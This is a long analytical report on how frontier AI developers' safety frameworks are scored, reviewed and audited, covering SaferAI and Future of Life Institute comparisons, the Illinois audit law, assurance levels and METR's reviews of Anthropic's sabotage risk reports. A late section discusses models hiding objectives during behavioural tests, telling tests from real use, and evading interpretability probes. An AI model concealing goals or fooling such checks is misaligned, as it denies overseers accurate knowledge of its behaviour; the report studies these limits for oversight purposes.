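SaferAI's scale has seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 10 if it barely mentions it. Stelling and colleagues explained each of the 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria) and suggested improvements. Their commentary runs to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per score.

The scale's wording can be misread as a judgement of what companies actually do. At 75 per cent, for example, "implementation appears thorough", although the researchers read only the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier edition with the same number of criteria, described the top score as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion. The scores show that the frameworks describe inadequate practices, but they can't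 support the headline's claim about the practices themselves, because a company may do more or less than it describes.

To combine the scores, researchers have to decide how much each criterion counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows how weights work in an earlier assessment with a very similar structure. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for covering known risks and 10 per cent for justifying the risks it left out. The two criteria count equally, so Anthropic got 30 per cent for known risks. That group makes up 40 per cent of risk identification, which in turn makes up 25 per cent of the total:

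30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3 points of the overall score

The criterion on coverage makes up 5 per cent of the total score (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25). If another scorer had given Anthropic 75 per cent on it instead of 50, the company's overall score would have risen by 1.25 points. A single judgement can therefore change the ranking of companies with similar scores.

Stelling and colleagues also give equal weight to four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards and their monitoring) and risk governance. The overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20 per cent or less. Each score is a weighted average of how fully a company's framework covers the criteria, and doesn't measure how many of its commitments the company keeps.

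An average can also hide large differences in the separate scores. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16 per cent overall, but xAI got 22 per cent for risk identification and 5 per cent for risk treatment, while NVIDIA got 14 per cent for each. The separate scores are more useful than the average to a customer who cares mainly about safeguards against misuse.

For some criteria, the scores reflect how much detail a company publishes. Amazon came first for security measures with 74 per cent, after publishing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI got zero because it said only that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards". Amazon's text is much easier to check, but a company with good security may prefer not to describe it to attackers.

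The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 per cent. This is good evidence that companies could promise more, since at least one company has already made each promise, but weaker evidence that a single company could make them all. Amazon, for example, runs a large cloud computing business and can describe its own encryption service, while a small developer may depend on a supplier for the same protection.

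No company scored above 10 per cent for finding unknown kinds of risk or for setting a numerical standard that its misuse safeguards must meet. A developer could do better on the second by promising, for example, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed.

Comparing scores over time requires the same criteria as well as the same scale. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI got 57 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 13 per cent. xAI had replaced its draft framework in the meantime, which may explain part of the fall. But the criterion had also changed, from requiring a tolerance for most risks to requiring one for all of them, so the two figures alone don't show how much xAI weakened its text.

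### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute leaves the judging to outside experts. For its 2026 index, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Only one domain covers safety frameworks. The others cover subjects such as current harms, whistleblowing and preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

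Seven reviewers then received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. Because each domain counts equally, a company's framework determines only a sixth of its overall grade.

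The reviewers graded against written standards but had no fixed weights within a domain. One reviewer could penalise a framework heavily for vague thresholds, while another could give more weight to who has the power to stop a release. This lets experts recognise a serious problem that a formula would count as one weak score among many, but it also makes the grades harder to reproduce. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company's average of 2.0 came from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F, though they would probably trust the three Cs more.

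Companies can use the survey to supply evidence they haven't published elsewhere. For example, the institute asks about financial and other ties between a company and the outside evaluators of its models, which could affect the evaluators' independence. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks for that as well as miss the chance to supply evidence. xAI had answered in every earlier edition but not in this one, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. The missing answers may have contributed, although the institute also reports that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

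The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Developer A answered that it had tested all five models before release, the reviewers would have no logs to check that against. The institute also finds it hard to tell whether a company does little or only discloses little.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

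Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. The order depends on the equal weights. If risk treatment counts twice as much as each of the other dimensions, the sum for each company includes it twice and the divisor rises from four to five:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Equal weights | Treatment doubled |
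|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 | 21.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 21.8 |

The order reverses if the weight of risk treatment rises from 25 per cent of the total to more than about 32 per cent. Someone who thinks safeguards matter more than plans for analysing risk could easily choose such a weight. First place also changes if risk identification counts double, with OpenAI scoring 33.0 and Anthropic 32.6.

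Changing the weights is less likely to reverse larger gaps. G42 came third with 24 per cent and beat OpenAI only on governance, by three points. Governance would have to count more than 13 times as much as each of the other dimensions for G42 to overtake OpenAI. So the table gives good reason to rank OpenAI's framework above G42's by SaferAI's standards, but very little reason to rank Meta's above Google DeepMind's.

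Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman (2025) runs, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5 per cent, according to Stelling and colleagues. Stein-Perlman collects public information on what companies are doing about safety, covering far more than their frameworks. One of his categories is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. Google DeepMind got 26 per cent for this, more than any other company, while Meta got zero.

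Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in scope. They gave Meta credit for describing specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and for more detailed promises to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other comparisons also count work such as safety research, which earns no points under SaferAI's rules.

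Scope probably explains most of the gap between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but it can't explain every difference between comparisons. In its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Even so, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. They may have weighted the indicators differently, and they had newer evidence, including an update to Google DeepMind's framework.

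Both comparisons rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in the top two. The rankings are not fully independent, because the institute's reviewers worked partly from SaferAI's evidence. If SaferAI had overlooked an important passage in a framework, the reviewers might have missed it too.

### Is it an audit of the document?

SaferAI's comparison has much of what an audit needs. The researchers took their criteria from an earlier paper, recorded their evidence and didn't work for the companies they assessed, though SaferAI had helped with one of the frameworks. But they lacked evidence of the companies' conduct, so Developer A would have got credit for its promise despite the late test, while a rival that tested every model on time without promising to would have got none. An auditor of the two companies' testing would have reached the opposite result.

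One could argue that the researchers audited the documents instead. For a claim about what a framework contains, the text is all the evidence an auditor needs. The researchers could read each framework in full, so they did not need to sample. ISO/IEC counts any stated expectation as a requirement, and a percentage is one way to express how far a document meets it.

This reply is mostly right about SaferAI's comparison, at least under ISO/IEC's broad definition. But the companies never agreed to SaferAI's criteria, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise or a law. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promised measures are good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that earns credit for promising outside audits and then hires auditors without enough expertise.

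The reply works less well for the other two designs. METR records which elements the frameworks share but doesn't require any company to include them, so a company that omits one hasn't failed a criterion. The Future of Life Institute does have grading standards, but each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, so the resulting grade is closer to an expert opinion than to a finding against preset criteria.

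A comparison could more clearly count as a document audit if its criteria came from a law. METR prints passages from SB 53 beside the elements they concern. That law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A lawyer could check every framework for this description, and any that lacked it would fail a legal requirement. But SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and the lawyer couldn't tell from the documents whether they do.

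### Scoring public conduct

Some comparisons score companies on evidence of what they have done rather than on what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers sixteen companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government from 2023 onwards. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and searched for public evidence that each company had carried them out. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent.

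These scores come closer to measuring adherence than SaferAI's do, because the criteria come from the companies' own commitments and the evidence concerns their behaviour. But the researchers could score only public behaviour. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen got zero. A zero might mean that a company protects its models badly, or that it keeps its security arrangements secret.

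The Future of Life Institute dealt with the same problem by leaving these security investments out of its index, because companies rarely disclose them. Leaving security out gives readers no information about an important risk, but scoring undisclosed security as zero may penalise companies that have good reason to keep it private. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they fulfil their commitments in a form others can verify.

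The institute also scores some of the companies' conduct. Besides the companies' own risk assessments, its reviewers consider benchmark results from outside groups such as Stanford University. These results are stronger evidence than a company's own account because someone else ran the tests, but they help only with commitments that the benchmarks measure.

Developer A would score well on its public conduct, because it published all five sets of results on time and only its logs show that one test was late. Researchers would more easily notice a missing document, such as the model card that xAI failed to publish when it released Grok 4.

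## Audits of a company against its own published framework

Someone has to read Developer A's logs to discover its late test, and must be free to report it. An audit of a company against its own framework therefore needs access to non-public records, an independent examiner and a report. The criteria come from the framework, though they are often imprecise.

### Turning a framework into checks

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, work out how a developer could voluntarily commission such an examination. They call it a compliance review because they associate "audit" with legal duties, formal procedures and higher assurance. They also distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is adequate. A compliance review could still meet ISO's definition of an audit. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to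 commissioning compliance reviews.

The reviewer can grade each commitment as written. This costs little and is easy for outsiders to follow, but it leaves vague promises open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can list the outcome each commitment should secure and the controls that secure it, and the reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each outcome. For Developer A, the outcome is that every model completes a cyber test before release. The controls could be a release system that blocks any model without a test record, a manager who signs the record, and a monthly comparison of test and release dates.

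A company can have all its controls in place and still break the promise. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the promised outcome is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use, stays accurate after deployment. The five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting after each release. A company could do both and still rely on an outdated safety case. The reviewer should also check the outcome wherever she can measure it, as she can with Developer A's test dates.

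A third method is to grade the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale. The company counts as complying with a commitment if the corresponding process reaches its target level. This could work for a promise to forecast when models will become dangerous, since one good forecast is weak evidence that the process is good. It works poorly for Developer A's promise, because a reviewer could find the testing process mature and count the promise as kept despite the late test.

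Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages. The last row of the table applies them to Developer A.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also system logs, test results and direct observation |
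| Method | Grade the commitments as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a full list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any plans | Delay some actions until compliant in a few key areas | Delay some actions until compliant in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
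| Would it reveal the late test? | Almost certainly not | Perhaps, if an email or employee mentions it | Yes, if the reviewer compares the logs with the release dates |

Under the minimalist package, Developer A could announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, even if the firm had not examined any logs.

Pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm makes sense because accountants know how to review compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while the reverse is true of evaluators such as METR. Homewood and colleagues count evaluators' existing relationships with developers as an advantage, since the two sides have probably already agreed on security arrangements. But they also advise companies to choose a reviewer that doesn't sell them other services, such as model evaluations, and few evaluation firms may have such a relationship with a developer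 without selling it those services.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Developer A could decline a voluntary review or keep the result to itself. Illinois will take that choice away from large developers under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), notes that the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in the California or New York law.

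The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

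Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that an outsider must audit developers' "compliance", which could mean compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to audits of AI models. The statute requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Under that section, a large developer must:

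- write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
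- regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

The audit therefore covers more than the framework but less than the Act. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections of the Act, which the audit does not cover, so the auditor would not have to check whether Developer A met the 72-hour deadline. She might still discover an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company responds to such events and she has to check whether it followed that description. Because she audits the company's conduct, she doesn't have to test any model unless checking a claim requires it.

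The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in such experts. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Unlike California's AB 1405, the Act does not expressly stop auditors from judging controls they designed, though their reports must disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

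The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies will struggle to show later what evidence supports her findings.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also cover the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and the people involved. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it normally has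 to describe and justify what it removes. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version.

A developer that doesn't commission the audit, or fails to comply with its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A critical audit report could lead the Attorney General to a violation, but the report is not itself a violation.

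### What "substantially complied" can mean

The Act does not define "substantially complied", so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same logs. An auditor of Developer A could count the conditions and find that the company met nine out of ten, or she could look at the consequences and treat the late test as a serious failure. She could also ask why the test was late, and treat an isolated slip more leniently than a release system that never checks for test records.

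The Act reduces this problem by requiring the auditor to describe material deviations as well, but it doesn't define "material" either. She should therefore decide what she will treat as material before she sees the evidence. For Developer A, it seems sensible to include any release without a completed test, since the promise exists to prevent such releases. Readers will learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict.

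The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, and frontier AI has no comparable set of rules. An auditor can borrow procedures from ISO's guidelines or ISAE 3000, which would help her deal with a conflict between a test log and the computing records, but not decide how hard a cyber test should be. Brundage and colleagues mention AEF-1, which they call the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI and which includes rules on auditors' independence and payment. AEF-1 is useful, but it doesn't cover everything Illinois requires auditors to examine, because it is a standard for evaluations. For now, the auditor will have to choose her standards and explain the choice when she describes her methods.

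### Four levels of assurance

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, presents the law as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. How much an auditor can verify depends on what she sees. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear to readers of an audit what the auditor saw and what she had to take on trust.

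| Level | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust | Example of what she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, some internal information, written statements from the company | Most of what the company tells her | She found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, months | Part of the system's inner workings, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff across the company | That her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her | The company followed its release procedure for a particular model |
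| AAL-3, several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring data, anything else she asks to examine | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, sites that she can inspect at short notice | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | The company stayed within an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

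An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss Developer A's late test because she would rely on the company's statement that it tests every model. An AAL-2 auditor would find it if her sample included the fifth model and that model's log was genuine. If someone had altered the log, she might need the continuous records available at AAL-3. AAL-4 is for companies willing to tamper with those records too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In their summary, they say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but later they describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and only AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if substantial investment began soon.

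AALs differ from the IAASB's two levels of assurance, although AAL-1 and the lower IAASB level are both called "limited assurance". The IAASB's levels describe how thoroughly a practitioner checks a given statement, whereas an AAL also determines how much of the company she examines. With the right logs, an accountant might give reasonable assurance about Developer A's five test dates within two weeks. An AAL-2 audit takes months because it covers more of the company's practices. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

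Illinois doesn't specify an assurance level, but its requirement of access to all reasonably necessary materials seems closer to AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $1 million or more. That is about the maximum penalty for a first failure to commission an audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to pay for a thorough one. Any further incentive would have to come from the higher penalty for later violations and the damage to the developer's reputation.

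### What METR has examined at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again read an unredacted version. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

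METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of Anthropic's report and some results of the company's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research.

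The lowest answer employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero. Five employees initially chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this miscount as a significant issue in its original review but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

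METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence alone was inadequate to establish this. METR also relied on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A press release saying that "METR agrees with our risk assessment" would be accurate but would leave out METR's criticism of the evidence.

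Whether METR's review counts as an audit depends on the definition. METR gathered evidence, documented its procedure and rated Anthropic's main claims for the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. This could meet ISO/IEC's broad definition, which allows general requirements, if the requirement is that a risk report's evidence should support its conclusions. The review fits ISO's requirement of independence less well, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review, and it let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. But a company that can suppress a report still has some control over the examiner, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

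METR's review examined a claim about risk, so it was not an audit of Anthropic's compliance with its framework under any of the definitions. If Anthropic had promised to survey 50 employees and asked only 16, a compliance auditor would have started by checking the number surveyed against that promise. METR might have criticised the small sample, as it did, but it had no reason to check whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

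A company can promise an outside review in its framework, and the wording determines what an auditor can hold it to. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, states that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of that report but had not done so. If the framework only allowed the trust to request a review, an auditor could not fault the company for the lack of one.

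METR has also gone beyond reviewing a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment also concerned risk, so a reassuring result would not have shown that the four companies were keeping their commitments.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The same standard applies to the external auditor in the White House accord of September 2026 and to the outside evaluators whom developers have pledged to embed in their companies. An external auditor can establish whether a company kept its commitments only if those commitments are the audit's criteria and the company lets the auditor see the relevant records. An auditor who checks only whether the company has a safety committee, for example, could give Developer A a good report without learning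 of the late test.

An evaluator embedded in the company might hear of a problem before a release because she is there when the company makes its decisions. An auditor who visits once a year would find out months later. But the embedded evaluator still needs criteria to judge the company against. Without them, she can only report what she observes. She may also become reluctant to criticise the people she works with, a risk known in the accountants' code as the familiarity threat. For both roles, outsiders need to know who can end the appointment and whether the company can block a report.

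Neither role automatically satisfies the Illinois law. A developer can follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state agency has designated it. One condition is that it requires independent audits under rules at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

### Passing by promising less

A company can pass an audit against its own framework by weakening a promise before it becomes inconvenient, or by promising very little in the first place. If Developer A had promised only to test each model within a week of release, all five models would have met the criterion, even though outsiders would still have used an untested model for four days.

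The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic weakened or voided its pledge to pause unilaterally. If one of Anthropic's models reached a danger threshold after the change and the company continued its work, an auditor applying the new text might find no breach, though she would have found one under the old pledge. A company may have good reasons for changing its pledge, but they would not affect her finding.

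The auditor can prevent a company from using a later framework to justify an earlier decision by applying the version that was in force on the day of each decision. That version can be hard to identify, because Illinois gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the Act doesn't specify which version counts in the meantime. Suppose Developer A releases an untested model on 4 June, then publishes a weaker framework on 28 June and says it adopted the text on 1 June. The auditor would need dated records of the internal decision to adopt it, and would also have to decide whether an unpublished change can release the company from a published promise. Since the Act requires developers to comply with a framework that they publish, she would have good reason to apply the old text.

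A company that weakens its framework must publish a justification, so customers and journalists can see the change. The company can still make the change with a poor justification, because the Act gives the auditor no power to reject it.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to use criteria from outside the company, which address weak promises more directly. If industry best practice were to test before release, an auditor could still criticize Developer A for promising only to test within a week. Illinois applies this idea in a limited way by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects. A developer must therefore include capability thresholds, but it can still set them very high.

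The Illinois penalties could encourage weaker promises, because a developer may have to pay $1 million for breaking a strict promise but nothing if it never made one. Structured comparisons create the opposite incentive, since SaferAI scores firm commitments higher than discretionary ones. A developer that weakened its framework to make audits easier would risk a lower public score. It is uncertain whether a bad score worries a company as much as a fine.

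An audit against a company's own promises is useful even if another company promises more. A hospital that chose a developer for its promise to test every model needs to find out whether the developer keeps that promise.

### Claims that behavioural tests can't settle

Auditors may also face claims that the usual tests cannot verify, however demanding the framework. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is true of claims that a model has no hidden objectives. In a behavioural test, an examiner gives the model tasks and observes its output. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same output as one that has none, so the examiner can't use the output to tell them apart.

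Probabilities show how far the argument goes. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If any such model would behave perfectly during the tests, a clean result is equally likely either way and the chance remains 5 per cent. If the tests would expose 30 per cent of such models, a clean result reduces the chance to:

(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6 per cent

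The tests then provide some evidence, but nothing close to proof. How strong that evidence is depends on how well models can hide, which nobody knows precisely. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models could distinguish tests from real use, so the problem is not just theoretical.

The paper accepts that behavioural tests work well for many claims, such as whether a model can perform a particular dangerous task or treats different groups differently. Its concern is that laws and policies now rely on the same tests for claims about what a model lacks. It examines 21 laws, policies and recommendations, and compares the access each seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually have. The two do not fully match in any of the seven main cases. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, comes closest, while California's SB 53 falls into the paper's worst category.

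The inventory is weaker evidence than the logical argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the primary source, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. The laws also probably don't all demand proof of what a model lacks. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but not to prove that no model would. An auditor can check whether the company carried out the tests it described, even if those tests could never reveal a hidden objective.

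Seth and Sankarapu allow for this by separating what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. Their argument therefore does little to undermine compliance audits, but it limits what readers can infer from them about safety. It is a more serious problem for risk reports, such as the sabotage reports METR reviewed, because in these a company claims that its models are unlikely to act against people's interests.

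They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for finding patterns in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If deception is rare, though, most flagged responses could still be honest. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

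A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring internal patterns. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want two further kinds of evidence, from changing parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes and from comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside examiner would repeat all three analyses in a secure environment, apply minimum standards set beforehand and publish the result even if the developer failed. The fixed criteria and guaranteed publication make this design closer to an audit than METR's reviews were.

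Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller experiments feasible on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but call the full set of analyses "aspirational" for models with more than 405 billion. More access to the company wouldn't necessarily reveal a model's hidden objective, because even an AAL-4 auditor looks mainly for deception by the developer, and a model could hide an objective from an honest developer.

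## What each kind of examination lets one say about compliance

Compliance means meeting an obligation. A company can promise to meet one, or have someone examine whether it did, without complying. ISO/IEC states in a note that its vocabulary, which defines audits and conformity assessments, does not address the concept of compliance. Since a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee, a company that holds one may still be breaking the law.

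Who can decide whether a company complied depends on the obligation. Nobody can settle whether a company kept a purely voluntary promise. An auditor can publish a finding, the company can dispute it, and readers have to decide whom to believe. If the obligation comes from a law, a court ultimately decides. The auditor's finding may be evidence, but the judge can reject it. A regulator's decision not to sue is not a finding of compliance, since the regulator may lack evidence or staff.

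An auditor can report that Developer A tested one of its five models four days after release. A lawyer can argue that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. She would first have to show that Developer A is large enough for the law to apply and that the promise was in force on the day of the release. Only a court could then decide whether Developer A broke the law.

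### The most one can say about Developer A

Each kind of examination supports a different conclusion about the company. The table adds a row for checks of public conduct, in which outsiders compare the company's promise with its publicly visible actions.

| Examination | Question | Criteria | Examiner | Evidence | Output | Strongest sentence about Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured comparison | What does the company promise, and how does that compare with others? | The researchers' own questions | Usually outside researchers | Published documents | Categories, scores or grades | "Its framework promises a cyber test of every model before release." |
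| Check of public conduct | Did the company visibly do what it promised? | The parts of the promise that outsiders can observe | Anyone | Release dates, published results | A list of what the company did and didn't do | "It published the results for all five models within 30 days." |
| Audit | How far did the company meet the criteria? | The promise, made precise beforehand | An internal or outside auditor | Logs, computing records, interviews | A report with findings | "It published on time for all five models but tested only four of them before release." |
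| Conformity assessment | Does the object fulfil the requirements? | A law, a standard or a precise promise | The company, a user or a third party | Whatever the scheme prescribes | A statement of conformity, or none | "These four models fulfil the testing requirement." |

The conformity assessment may be as thorough as the audit, yet its sentence tells readers less, because it leaves out the fifth model.

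An audit that includes the logs gives the best evidence on whether Developer A kept its promise, but the hospital choosing between developers still needs the comparison to find out whether a rival promises more.

### Grok 4 and the two ways to misread a document

Someone who judges companies by their documents can overrate one that promises a lot and does little, or underrate one that does good work without describing it. xAI's release of Grok 4 could lead to either mistake.

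xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The missing card didn't change a word of the framework. A researcher who scored only the framework would therefore have given xAI the same credit for its promise the day after the release as the day before.

The public evidence supports the claim that xAI released Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually report their tests. That isn't enough to conclude that xAI didn't test the model, since a company can run tests and publish nothing. A company that does this breaks a promise to share results but not a promise to test.

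Whether a promise has been broken depends partly on its wording. A company that promises to share results but sets no deadline can always say they are on their way. Developer A can't say this after its deadline, because anyone can see on the 31st day whether the results have been shared.

Researchers can avoid overrating companies by checking their conduct as well as their text, and avoid underrating them by treating missing information as unknown. Suppose a researcher scores ten companies on their testing. Six publish enough to be scored and average 70 per cent, while the other four publish nothing. If she gives those four zero, the average for all ten is 42 per cent. If all four test perfectly, it is 82 per cent. She could report the whole range, which is less satisfying than a single number but doesn't present silence as bad practice.

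### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a developer keeps its testing promise. It then receives a piece of evidence, such as a clean audit report. If *k* is the share of promise-keepers that would produce this evidence, and *b* the share of promise-breakers that would, the new chance is:

0.60*k* ÷ (0.60*k* + 0.40*b*)

The table uses invented rates for three kinds of evidence. A "good result" from a text is simply that the promise appears in it.

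| Evidence | Keepers with a good result | Breakers with a good result | Chance that the promise is kept after a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text that reads the same either way | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| A strict audit | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
| A lenient audit | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |

If 60 of 100 companies keep the promise and 40 break it, the strict auditor passes 54 of the keepers and eight of the breakers, so 54 of the 62 companies that pass are keepers, or 87 per cent. The lenient auditor passes 57 keepers and 28 breakers, so only 67 per cent of those that pass are keepers. Reading the text doesn't help the hospital tell the two groups apart, so its estimate stays at 60 per cent.

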